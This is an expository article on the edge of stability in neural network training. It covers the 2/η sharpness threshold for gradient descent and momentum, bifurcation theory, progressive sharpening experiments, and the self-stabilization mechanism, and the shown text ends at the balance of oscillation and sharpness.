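# The edge of stability in neural network training: an optimizer's instability threshold and what it implies

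## Gradient descent, curvature and the stability limit

The edge of stability is a regime of neural network training in which the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, runs at the border between converging and diverging. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) named the regime in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, after finding that gradient descent typically reaches this border and stays there when it uses the whole training set at every step. The border is at a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, which can be derived in two lines with basic calculus.

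### The loss and the update rule

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write θ for the whole list of them. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does with those weights: it is the average error over the training examples, for instance the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

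θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, also called the step size. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the entire training set at each step. Practical training mostly uses a small random sample called a mini-batch instead, which makes the analysis harder. The limit of 2/η applies to the full-batch version.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. With one weight, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With many weights, the Hessian describes it, a matrix of the second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. Because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along that direction. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward, a negative one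 means it curves downward, and zero means it has no curvature.

Sharpness, written λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss Hessian. Other authors have used the word for various quantities connected with how well a network does on new data, but Cohen and colleagues use it only for this eigenvalue and claim no such connection.

### Where the number 2 comes from

Take a single weight x and a loss shaped like a parabola, L(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with curvature a > 0. The minimum lies at m = −b/a, and the gradient is ax + b, which is the same as a(x − m). Putting this into the update rule and subtracting m from both sides gives

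xₜ₊₁ − m = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − m)

Each step multiplies the error, the signed distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηa. After t steps, the error is (1 − ηa)^t times its starting value, so how the error changes depends on the size and sign of 1 − ηa.

If ηa is below 1, the multiplier is between 0 and 1, and the weight approaches the minimum from one side. At ηa = 1 it reaches the minimum in a single step. Between 1 and 2 the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step and ends up closer each time. With ηa = 1.5, for example, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. At exactly 2 the weight alternates between two points indefinitely. Above 2 the error grows without bound. With ηa = 2.2, an error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then about −1.73.

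This is because the slope of a parabola is proportional to the distance from the minimum, so each step is ηa times that distance. A step longer than the distance overshoots the minimum, and one longer than twice the distance ends farther from the minimum than it began.

Gradient descent diverges when a > 2/η. This condition limits the learning rate to 2/a for a given curvature, or the curvature to 2/η for a given learning rate. The second reading is more useful for neural networks, where the learning rate is often fixed while the curvature changes during training.

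*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the same algebra appears in numerical analysis when we solve the differential equation du/dt = −λu by the explicit Euler method, which replaces smooth motion with steps of length η. The true solution decays to zero for every positive λ, but the Euler solution does so only while ηλ < 2. Gradient descent is the Euler method applied to gradient flow, the smooth path the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Gradient flow never overshoots the bottom of a valley, however steep its walls, so the instability comes from the finite step size.

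### Many weights at once

A quadratic loss in many dimensions has a constant Hessian, and gradient descent on it splits into independent one-dimensional problems, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The coordinate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue aᵢ follows the parabola rule with multiplier 1 − ηaᵢ. Gradient descent therefore diverges if even one eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, so its stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness.

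The multiplier is 1 along a direction of zero curvature, so the position along it never changes. Along a direction of negative curvature, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive learning rate, so the weights diverge. The comparison with 2/η therefore determines stability only for quadratics without negative eigenvalues.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with two eigenvalues, 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, the threshold is about 22.2, above both eigenvalues. The multipliers are −0.8 along the sharp direction and 0.91 along the flat one, so gradient descent converges, although the error along the sharp direction changes sign at each step. At η = 0.11, the threshold drops to about 18.2. The flat direction still converges, slightly faster than before, with a multiplier of 0.89. The sharp direction now has a multiplier of −1.2, so the error along it grows about 9,100-fold in 50 steps.

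Such a divergence can begin without showing in the loss at first. Suppose the run at η = 0.11 starts with an error of 1 along the flat direction and 0.001 along the sharp one. The sharp error grows from the first step, but the loss falls for 17 steps because the shrinking flat error dominates it. The loss rises from the 18th step on.

The example also shows why a learning rate close to the limit is useful. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, while the flattest determines how many steps are needed. Cutting the flat error by a factor of 1,000 takes 74 steps at η = 0.09 but 135 at η = 0.05, even though the smaller rate removes the sharp error in one step.

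### The descent lemma

Real losses are not quadratic, and their curvature changes from place to place. The standard tool for handling this is the descent lemma, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state as follows. If the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, then one step of gradient descent satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − ½η(2 − ηℓ) ‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The formula is a balance of gain and cost. Following the slope for one step would lower the loss by η‖∇L‖² if the slope stayed the same, and curvature can take back at most ½ℓη²‖∇L‖². As long as η is below 2/ℓ, the gain is the larger of the two and the loss must fall, unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed drop is greatest at η = 1/ℓ, and this is where the popular advice to set the learning rate to one over the sharpness comes from.

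That advice is about the worst case for a single step. In the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, it gives η = 0.05, which is the slower choice over a whole run.

The curvature bound ℓ has to hold wherever the steps go. For example, the double-well loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4 has minima at u = 1 and u = −1. Its curvature, 3u² − 1, equals 2 at both minima but grows without limit farther out, so no single ℓ bounds it on the whole line. At η = 0.5, a weight that starts near either minimum converges very quickly, but one that starts at u = 3 moves to −9, then to 351, and diverges.

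When the learning rate is above 2/ℓ, the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds the current loss, so the loss can increase, but for a general loss it need not. Damian and colleagues note that the lemma is tight on quadratics, where any learning rate above 2/ℓ makes the loss grow exponentially. They find that the lemma does not predict how the loss behaves for neural networks, since it keeps falling, unevenly, at a sharpness where the guarantee no longer holds. The quadratic calculation still describes how the instability starts. Around any set of weights, the loss is approximately quadratic over short distances, and if the sharpness there exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on that quadratic would diverge.

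### Momentum moves the limit

Many optimizers use momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. In Polyak's version, also known as the heavy ball method, each step updates a velocity vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ − η∇L(θₜ) and adds it to the weights. The momentum coefficient β satisfies 0 ≤ β < 1 and is often 0.9. Nesterov's version is the same except that it evaluates the gradient at the look-ahead point θₜ + βvₜ.

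Both have a stability threshold of their own on quadratics:

| Optimizer | Sharpness limit | With β = 0.9 | With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | about 1.36/η | about 136 |

Cohen and colleagues trace the Polyak limit to earlier work, including a 1989 signal-processing paper by Tugay and Tanik, and prove the Nesterov limit themselves, apparently for the first time. Both formulas follow from the borderline case, in which the weight bounces between x and −x around a minimum at zero. After jumping from −x to x, the weight has velocity 2x. With Polyak momentum the next position is x + 2βx − ηax, and setting this equal to −x gives ηa = 2 + 2β. The velocity pushes outward, against the gradient step, so it takes a stronger gradient to overshoot. With Nesterov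 momentum the gradient is taken at the look-ahead point (1 + 2β)x, where it is larger because the point is farther from the minimum. This makes the overshoot worse, and the same calculation gives the lower limit.

Nesterov momentum tolerates more sharpness than plain gradient descent when the two move at the same speed, even though its limit in the table is lower. On a constant slope, the velocity builds up to 1/(1 − β) times the plain step, which is ten times at β = 0.9. Plain gradient descent would need η = 0.1 to move as fast, and its sharpness limit would then be 20.

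### Maps, fixed points and bifurcations

The mathematics of such thresholds is older and more general than optimization. An iterated map is a rule f, applied repeatedly, that turns a system's current state into its next one. A fixed point is a state that f leaves unchanged. Gradient descent is the map f(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), and its fixed points are the minima, saddles and maxima of L, where the gradient is zero.

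The stability of a fixed point depends on what the map f does to small deviations from it. With one variable, the map multiplies a small deviation by the derivative of f at the fixed point. With several variables, the matrix of partial derivatives of f replaces the derivative, and its eigenvalues are the multipliers. Kuznetsov's *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* states that a fixed point is stable if every multiplier has absolute value less than 1. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the matrix for gradient descent as I − η∇²L, where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the Hessian. The multipliers are therefore 1 − ηλᵢ, one for each Hessian eigenvalue λᵢ, so the calculation on the parabola also applies to any smooth loss near a minimum.

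In the double well, the hump at u = 0 has curvature −1 and multiplier 1 + η, so it is unstable at every learning rate. The two minima have multiplier 1 − 2η. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.6, which only makes the weights converge faster. Raising η past 1 takes the multiplier below −1, and the minima stop attracting nearby weights. This loss of stability is a bifurcation, which Kuznetsov defines as a change in the topological type of the system's whole pattern of orbits as a parameter varies.

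Multipliers can be complex numbers, so "size less than 1" means that the multiplier lies inside the circle of radius 1 in the complex plane. When one parameter varies, a multiplier can reach that circle in only three ways, barring coincidences.

A real multiplier can reach +1. The standard example is the map x → α + x + x², which has two fixed points when α is negative, one stable and one unstable. As α rises, they approach each other, merge at α = 0 and disappear, which is called a fold bifurcation. For gradient descent, 1 − ηλᵢ = 1 requires λᵢ = 0 at any learning rate. A fold therefore reflects a change in the loss itself, such as a valley flattening until it has no bottom, and a smaller learning rate would not prevent it.

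At ηλ = 2, the real multiplier 1 − ηλ reaches −1, and deviations flip sign at every step. An orbit of period two appears at this crossing, which is called a flip bifurcation or period doubling. Whether the orbit attracts nearby states depends on the loss's third and fourth derivatives, which are zero for a quadratic.

A pair of complex multipliers can also cross the unit circle together, which requires at least two dimensions. This is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Deviations then rotate around the fixed point as they grow, and typically a closed curve forms around the point, along which the state moves. *Discrete Dynamics of a Phytoplankton-Zooplankton Model with Toxin-Mediated Interactions* (2025) interprets this as a change from steady coexistence of predator and prey to lasting oscillation.

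The complex-pair case is the discrete counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation in continuous-time systems. Kitavtsev's *Nonlinear Systems* (2019) works through the simplest Hopf example, in which a state circles the origin at a steady rate while its distance ρ from the origin obeys dρ/dt = ρ(α − ρ²). Every orbit spirals inward when α is zero or negative, but when α is positive the origin repels and nearby orbits settle on a cycle of radius √α.

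In engineering, the Hopf bifurcation is the standard model for the onset of self-excited vibration, in which a steady source of power sustains an oscillation. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, gives the 1940 collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge as the notorious case. The bridge's twisting controlled the forces that drove it, so the wind did not have to blow in rhythm. *Nonlinear dynamic interactions between flow-induced galloping and shell-like buckling* (2014) locates the onset of galloping, a related wind-driven vibration, at the wind speed where the air's push exactly cancels the structure's damping. Above that speed, the linear equations predict an oscillation that grows forever, and Jenkins stresses that only the nonlinear terms can determine the cycle it eventually settles into.

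Gradient descent with learning rate η loses stability when the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, passes 2/η. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues λᵢ are real, and so are the multipliers 1 − ηλᵢ that each step applies along the eigenvectors. At the threshold, the multiplier for the largest eigenvalue reaches −1. Polyak momentum with coefficient β also allows complex multipliers, which can make the weights swing around a minimum like a damped pendulum. But the two multipliers for each eigenvector have product β, so a complex pair has size √β, which is below 1 and therefore stable. Momentum thus also loses stability through a real multiplier reaching −1, which happens when the sharpness rises to (2 + 2β)/η.

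## What happens to sharpness during training

The curvature of a neural network's loss, unlike that of a quadratic loss, changes as the weights move. The sharpness can therefore start far below the threshold of 2/η and cross it later, even if the learning rate stays fixed.

Under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η, a pattern Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. It may dip briefly, mostly at the very start, before rising again. Once it reaches 2/η, training enters the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η and the loss fluctuates from step to step while falling over longer periods. These patterns have been observed in experiments, but the quadratic analysis does not predict the rise or the hovering.

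### The founding experiments

Most of the detailed measurements come from one small network. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each, every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, and the nonlinearity is the S-shaped function tanh. Cohen and colleagues trained it by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used two losses, mean squared error and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

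Progressive sharpening does not depend on instability. In one run, η was 2/600, which puts the instability threshold at 600, and the sharpness never reached it. With the squared error, the sharpness still rose throughout training, apart from a short dip at the beginning, until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly.

At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness did reach it. The researchers paused training there, recorded the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, and then tracked the weights' position along it. The weights swung back and forth with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola whose multiplier is below −1. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling. About 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked. It then came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. Over the first 1,000 steps after the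 crossing, the loss continued to fall, though unevenly.

One experiment tested how well a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts training. It stopped the run at several points, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation around the current weights, and continued gradient descent on that. Before the edge of stability, the approximate loss nearly matched the real one. At the edge, the approximate loss soon diverged, while training on the real loss kept making progress. Terms beyond the second derivatives must therefore keep the oscillation from growing without bound.

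Training continues to push the sharpness upward after it reaches 2/η, but the instability counteracts that push. Cohen and colleagues showed this by training at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps, by which time the sharpness had settled near 200, and then cutting the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. They compare the result to constrained optimization, minimizing the loss subject to a cap of 2/η on the sharpness.

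The same pattern appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the same 5,000 images, with both losses, and in a Transformer trained on a small language-modeling task. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rise to near 2/η, so several directions can be close to instability at once. With Polyak or Nesterov momentum, the sharpness levels off at that method's own stability limit instead of 2/η.

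### The price of a stable learning rate

Runs at different learning rates are easier to compare if training time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by η. On that scale, the sharpness curves of the tanh network coincide until each reaches its own threshold, 2/η. Until then, every run follows the path of gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If λmax is the highest sharpness along this path, a run with a learning rate below 2/λmax never reaches the edge of stability, while a run with a higher rate leaves the path where the sharpness reaches 2/η. This rule works for many networks but not all. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent did not track gradient flow closely in their Transformer or in a deep linear network.

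In standard image networks, the sharpness λmax can be very large. When a VGG network, a common convolutional design, was trained on the full CIFAR-10 set by numerically integrating gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. To remain stable at that peak, gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster, even though the stability threshold at that rate is 12.5, less than 1% of the peak on the gradient flow path.

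The gap is smaller for the tanh network. Training it with cross-entropy took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 steps at a larger one that reached the edge of stability.

Progressive sharpening also undermines the advice to set the learning rate to one over the current sharpness, because a rate that follows this rule keeps shrinking. When Cohen and colleagues compared the two directly, training was faster with the rate fixed at one over the *initial* sharpness, although the loss often rose from one step to the next.

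### What earlier work had seen

Several groups had observed parts of this before 2021. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) measured the sharpness at the end of training. The researchers trained small networks by gradient descent on 1,000 images, five times at each learning rate, until the loss was below 0.0001. One task used two classes of CIFAR-10 and the other FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

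| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Final sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Final sharpness, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 198.9 | 53.5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | diverged | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | diverged | 0.4 |

Stability requires only that the final sharpness be no more than 2/η, but in most cases it was almost exactly 2/η. Wu and colleagues suggested that sharp minima may be far more numerous than flat ones, so an optimizer usually ends at one about as sharp as stability allows. They did not expect the match to persist at very small learning rates, and on FashionMNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, the final sharpness was well below the limit of 200. Cohen and colleagues explain the match by progressive sharpening, which would mean that the FashionMNIST run finished before its sharpness had risen to the limit.

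The oscillation was also known. *A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) found that the loss had a minimum between consecutive positions of the weights and that consecutive gradients pointed in partly opposite directions, as would happen if the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley. The gradients opposed each other more strongly in full-batch gradient descent than in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses mini-batches.

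Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, found that SGD soon reaches a region where its steps are so long that moving along the sharpest direction alone would, on average, raise the loss. Cohen and colleagues also credit them with observing that the sharpness rises early in training and peaks at a lower level with larger learning rates or smaller batches. When Jastrzębski's group modified SGD to remove all movement along the top eigenvector, the sharpness rose further than usual. This was early evidence that movement in the sharpest direction limits the sharpness.

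In a 2020 paper on the "break-even point", Jastrzębski and others conjectured that SGD increases the sharpness for as long as SGD remains stable. Their stability criterion becomes λ ≤ 2/η when the batch is the whole training set, so the conjecture essentially describes the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues credit them with the conjecture and note that the 2020 paper contains no full-batch experiments, so the precise plateau at 2/η had not been observed.

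### Where the rise is small or absent

How far the sharpness rises depends on the network and the task. Cohen and colleagues isolated these effects by using gradient flow, where instability has no effect. The sharpness rose more in deeper networks (they tested one to four hidden layers) and on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, and less on easy tasks. For a shallow network on a simple task, a learning rate small enough to keep training stable may be practical.

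Width has the opposite effect, at least with cross-entropy. Peak sharpness fell as the hidden layers grew from 32 to 1,024 units. Under a particular scaling of the weights, theory predicts no progressive sharpening in the limit of infinite width, because the Hessian barely changes during training. The network also fits the data without changing its internal features much in that limit, so *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links sharpening to feature learning. But Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, found that the trend with width may not hold for squared error at ordinary widths.

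With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. The reason lies in the structure of the Hessian. For a network with a single output z, it is approximately

∇²L ≈ average over examples of ℓ″(z) · g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The products g gᵀ measure how sensitive the output is to the weights. For the squared error (with the usual factor of ½), ℓ″ is always 1, so the sharpness follows this sensitivity. For the two-class version of cross-entropy, ℓ″ = p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

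Late in training, the network already classifies most examples correctly, and gradient descent can lower the loss further by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p, the predicted probability of the correct class, toward 1. Cohen and colleagues checked this on a network trained to distinguish airplanes from automobiles. As the network became more confident, ℓ″, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, shrank and the sharpness fell. Meanwhile, the largest eigenvalue of the averaged g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, kept rising. So the late drop in sharpness does not mean that the network's output has become less sensitive to its weights.

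Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using each batch's statistics, produces other exceptions. With squared error, the sharpness sometimes started very high, dropped steeply and never recovered. At very small learning rates, the sharpness of some normalized networks stayed below 2/η at the weights produced by each step and reached it only at points between successive steps. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero, the plateau sometimes began slightly below 2/η.

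Changing the training objective can alter the pattern more. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs altered to raise its error. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that sharpness rises at first, as in ordinary training, but then oscillates with a downward trend.

### Why the sharpness rises

Cohen and colleagues left open why sharpness rises during training. Sharpness λ rises when a small step down the gradient of the loss L also increases λ, that is, when −∇L · ∇λ > 0. This condition only restates the rise, and Damian and colleagues assume it in their account of the edge of stability. Explaining the rise requires showing why fitting the data should lead toward higher curvature.

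A network with two weights shows one reason sharpness can rise during training. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it has a single training example with input 1 and target 4, so the loss is L = ½(uv − 4)². Any weights with uv = 4 fit the example perfectly, and the sharpness there is u² + v². Under gradient flow from u = v = 0.1, the weights stay equal, and the sharpness is the larger of 4 − u² and 3u² − 4. It starts at 3.99, dips to 2 when u² = 2, and rises to 8 at the solution u = v = 2.

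The output is a product, so the weights have to grow to reach the target. This growth raises the curvature, because a larger v makes the output more sensitive to u, and vice versa. Starting from u = v = 3, however, the product is too large, so the weights shrink and the sharpness falls from 23 to 8. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds the same dependence on the initial weights in a larger solvable model, with sharpening from small weights and flattening from large ones.

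Linear networks, in which each layer just multiplies by a matrix, allow similar calculations. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) approximates the sharpness of a two-layer linear network by ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², where each norm is the most that the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. The approximation improves as training goes on. The paper attributes the common early dip to weights that shrink while the output is still aligning with the labels, and the later rise to their growth. (The dip in the two-weight example has another cause, since those weights grow throughout: it comes from the shrinking error.)

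#### Difficulty, depth and the last layer

The most quantitative account comes from Yoo and colleagues, who studied a linear network of depth D with one neuron per layer. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here the sum runs over the independent directions in the input data, σᵢ measures how strongly the inputs vary along a direction, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that depends on it. A direction contributes a lot when it matters for the labels but the inputs hardly vary along it, because only large weights can then pick it up. If N is the number of examples and the layers start out balanced in size, the sharpness at the end of gradient flow is close to

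(σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁ is the largest of the σᵢ.

The formula accounts for the effect of dataset size. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Q averaged 0.22 with 100 images and 44.44 with 1,000, and the predicted sharpness of a two-layer network rose from 365 to 5,243. The exponent grows with the depth D, so the formula also predicts that extra layers raise the sharpness when Q is above 1 and lower it when Q is below 1. For five layers, the predicted sharpness is 231 with 100 images and 16,391 with 1,000.

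Yoo and colleagues then trained much larger networks on many random subsets of the data. The correlation between predicted and measured final sharpness was 0.99 in a five-layer linear network of width 2,048 and 0.81 in a four-layer tanh network trained on pictures of house numbers. The effect of depth reversed between hard and easy datasets, as predicted. The predicted sharpness values did not match the measured ones, which is unsurprising because they derived the formula for a network with one neuron per layer. The formula is therefore better at ranking datasets by how much sharpening they cause than at predicting the threshold learning rate for a real network.

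Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, looked for a simple indicator that works in nonlinear networks too, and settled on the size of the last layer. The output depends on every earlier weight through the last layer's weights A, so a larger A makes it more sensitive to all of them. With the squared error, gradient flow changes the squared length of A at the rate

d‖A‖²/dt = (4/n) (Y − F) · F

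where n is the number of examples, F lists the predictions and Y the labels. If the predictions are a fraction c of the labels, the right-hand side is proportional to c(1 − c), which is positive for c between 0 and 1. The last layer therefore grows for as long as the network undershoots its targets.

‖A‖² and the sharpness moved in the same direction at most steps in linear networks, deeper fully connected networks and ResNet-18, a standard image network. The general argument assumes this correlation without proving it. The more rigorous proof covers two-layer linear networks under further conditions. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) describes a related proposal by MacDonald and colleagues, who link sharpness to how strongly the output responds to changes in the *input* and show that this response has to become large for the loss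 to fall.

#### Irrelevant features and uncertain examples

Growing weights need not raise the curvature in the direction that is being learned. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, built a model whose input has two features. The first varies widely but is irrelevant, like the background color of a photograph, and the second varies little but determines the answer. The network has one shared weight α and a separate weight for each feature, β₁ and β₂:

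L = ½λ₁(αβ₁)² + ½λ₂(αβ₂ − 1)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of the two features, and λ₁ is at least 100. Gradient descent increases α to fit the answer. But the curvature along β₁ is λ₁α², so progress on the useful feature makes the loss steeper along the useless one. With λ₁ = 100 and η = 1/20, this curvature reaches the threshold of 40 when α is about 0.63. The oscillation is then almost entirely along β₁, while β₂ keeps moving steadily toward its target.

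Liu and colleagues prove that the sharpness rises before it reaches the threshold of 2/η and for a while after crossing it. Their proof requires special starting weights, at which the sharpness is already more than half the threshold, and clips β₁ so that it doesn't grow too large. The model is still useful because it explains why an unstable direction can coexist with steady learning, which a network with a single input feature cannot show.

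In all these models the output becomes more sensitive to the weights, but the other factor in the Hessian, ℓ″, can also rise. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves this for a very small classifier, under specific starting conditions and with training data that no straight boundary can separate. During the steps the proof covers, the network becomes less certain about its examples, the opposite of what causes the late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy. The probabilities move toward ½, where p(1 − p) is largest, and the sharpness increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η.

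Training on mini-batches can also cause sharpness to rise. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* finds that SGD increases sharpness when some outputs have noisier labels than others, even at vanishingly small learning rates. In the paper's linear network, this effect disappears when training switches to full-batch gradient descent, so it cannot explain the original full-batch results.

#### How much the optimizer matters

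In all the minimal models, the cause lies in the network, the loss and the data. Lee and Lee tested this in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) by keeping those three fixed and changing the optimizer. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights with ten optimizers, including plain SGD and several kinds of momentum, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upward. Each run lasted 200,000 steps. They also trained a convolutional network and a small vision Transformer. The batches of 4,096 images were large enough to resemble full-batch training.

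Momentum makes steps longer, so runs were compared by an effective learning rate h. This is η multiplied by the factor by which the optimizer amplifies a constant gradient, which is ten for Polyak momentum at β = 0.9. When plotted against h, the final sharpness and loss of the different optimizers fell almost exactly on one curve until each optimizer reached its own edge of stability.

They divide this curve into three regimes. At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness ends below its starting value and the loss hardly changes. At intermediate rates, the sharpness rises and the loss falls quickly. At high rates, the sharpness is inversely proportional to h, and the optimizer's stability limit sets its level. This division partly reflects how far each run got. A run of 200,000 steps at h = 10⁻⁷ covers a training time of just 0.02, so it may show only the early dip in sharpness. Lee and Lee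 find that the low-rate runs do overlap when plotted against training time.

The shape of the shared curve differed among the three architectures, and the researchers call it a "material property" of the learning problem. They also found that sharpness shows a net rise only if it starts below the edge. If the learning rate is high enough to put the edge below the initial sharpness, sharpness falls to the edge instead. Their result is good evidence that momentum does not cause progressive sharpening. However, it does not show what in the network and data produces the curve, and the experiments covered only one dataset and no adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

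Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues for a more general force toward 2/η, one that does not depend on the architecture. The argument starts from an exact formula for one step d of gradient descent:

change in loss = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr)

where r is an average of the curvature along the step. Adding this up over a run gives

weighted average of r = 2/η − 2(L₀ − L_K)/E

Here L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and end, E is the sum of all squared step lengths, and the average gives longer steps more weight. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if E keeps growing, the last term approaches zero and the average curvature along the steps approaches 2/η. Litman confirmed this in runs of 4,000 steps at four learning rates.

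The condition on E matters. On a parabola with curvature 1 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, but the average of r stays at 1. This is consistent with the formula because the steps shrink so fast that E stays small. The same happens in any network that converges at a stable learning rate, as the tanh network did at η = 2/600. The identity explains why a run that keeps taking sizable steps without diverging must have an average curvature near 2/η. It does not explain why a neural network's curvature rises instead of its steps shrinking toward zero. Litman also notes that the theorem does not predict how long training spends near the threshold.

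Weight growth during fitting is the best-supported cause of rising sharpness under squared error, because formulas based on it predict which datasets cause more sharpening. But the VGG network's sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6, and no theory can yet derive a rise like that from the network's architecture and data. Researchers also don't know how much of such a rise comes from growing weights, large irrelevant features, or the loss function itself. Yoo and colleagues still called the mechanisms "poorly understood" in 2025.

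## Why training does not diverge past the threshold

Once the sharpness of a neural network's loss passes 2/η, the oscillation along the sharpest direction grows until the sharpness drops, and then the oscillation shrinks. Damian and colleagues call this feedback self-stabilization. They derive it from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

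When the weights bounce across a valley, at a distance x from its floor along the sharpest direction, the loss is about ½λx² higher than on the floor, where λ is the sharpness. A smaller x or a smaller λ would reduce this excess. λ has little effect on the loss while x is tiny, but once x is large, the loss slopes noticeably toward places where the valley is wider, and gradient descent follows that slope.

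A Taylor expansion of the gradient shows how strong the effect is. Let u be the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, and let ∇λ be the gradient of the sharpness with respect to the weights. At a displacement x along u from a point θ on the valley floor,

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L + λxu + ½x²∇λ

with everything on the right evaluated at θ. The term λxu also appears for a quadratic loss, and it causes the bouncing. The term ½x²∇λ comes from the third derivatives. It contains ∇λ because the sharpness is the curvature along u, and u is the direction in which that curvature is largest. A slight turn of u therefore doesn't change the curvature to first order, so the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along u, is exactly the gradient of λ.

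Each step of gradient descent on the loss thus includes a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². Because x is squared, the sharpness step has the same direction on both sides of the valley. These steps accumulate, while the bouncing across the valley cancels out.

### The two equations

Let y be the excess of the sharpness over the threshold, so that λ = 2/η + y. Damian and colleagues define two constants:

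α = −∇L · ∇λ and β = ‖∇λ‖²

The first, α, measures progressive sharpening. Without any oscillation, the sharpness would rise by ηα per step. The second, β, measures how strongly a given oscillation pushes the sharpness down. If x′ and y′ are the values after one step, then

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²)

The first equation is the parabola rule with curvature 2/η + y, since 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). The second comes from taking the dot product of the step −η(∇L + ½x²∇λ) with ∇λ, which gives the change in sharpness. The ∇L term contributes ηα and the ∇λ term contributes −½ηβx². Damian and colleagues obtain the same two equations. Their short derivation assumes that ∇λ is perpendicular to u and that neither ∇L nor ∇λ has a component in a curved direction. In their main theorem, they drop these assumptions and track the errors.

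The two effects balance when y = 0 and x² = 2α/β. The weights then alternate between two points at equal distances from the valley floor, and the sharpness stays at 2/η. On a quadratic loss, β is zero and no such balance exists.

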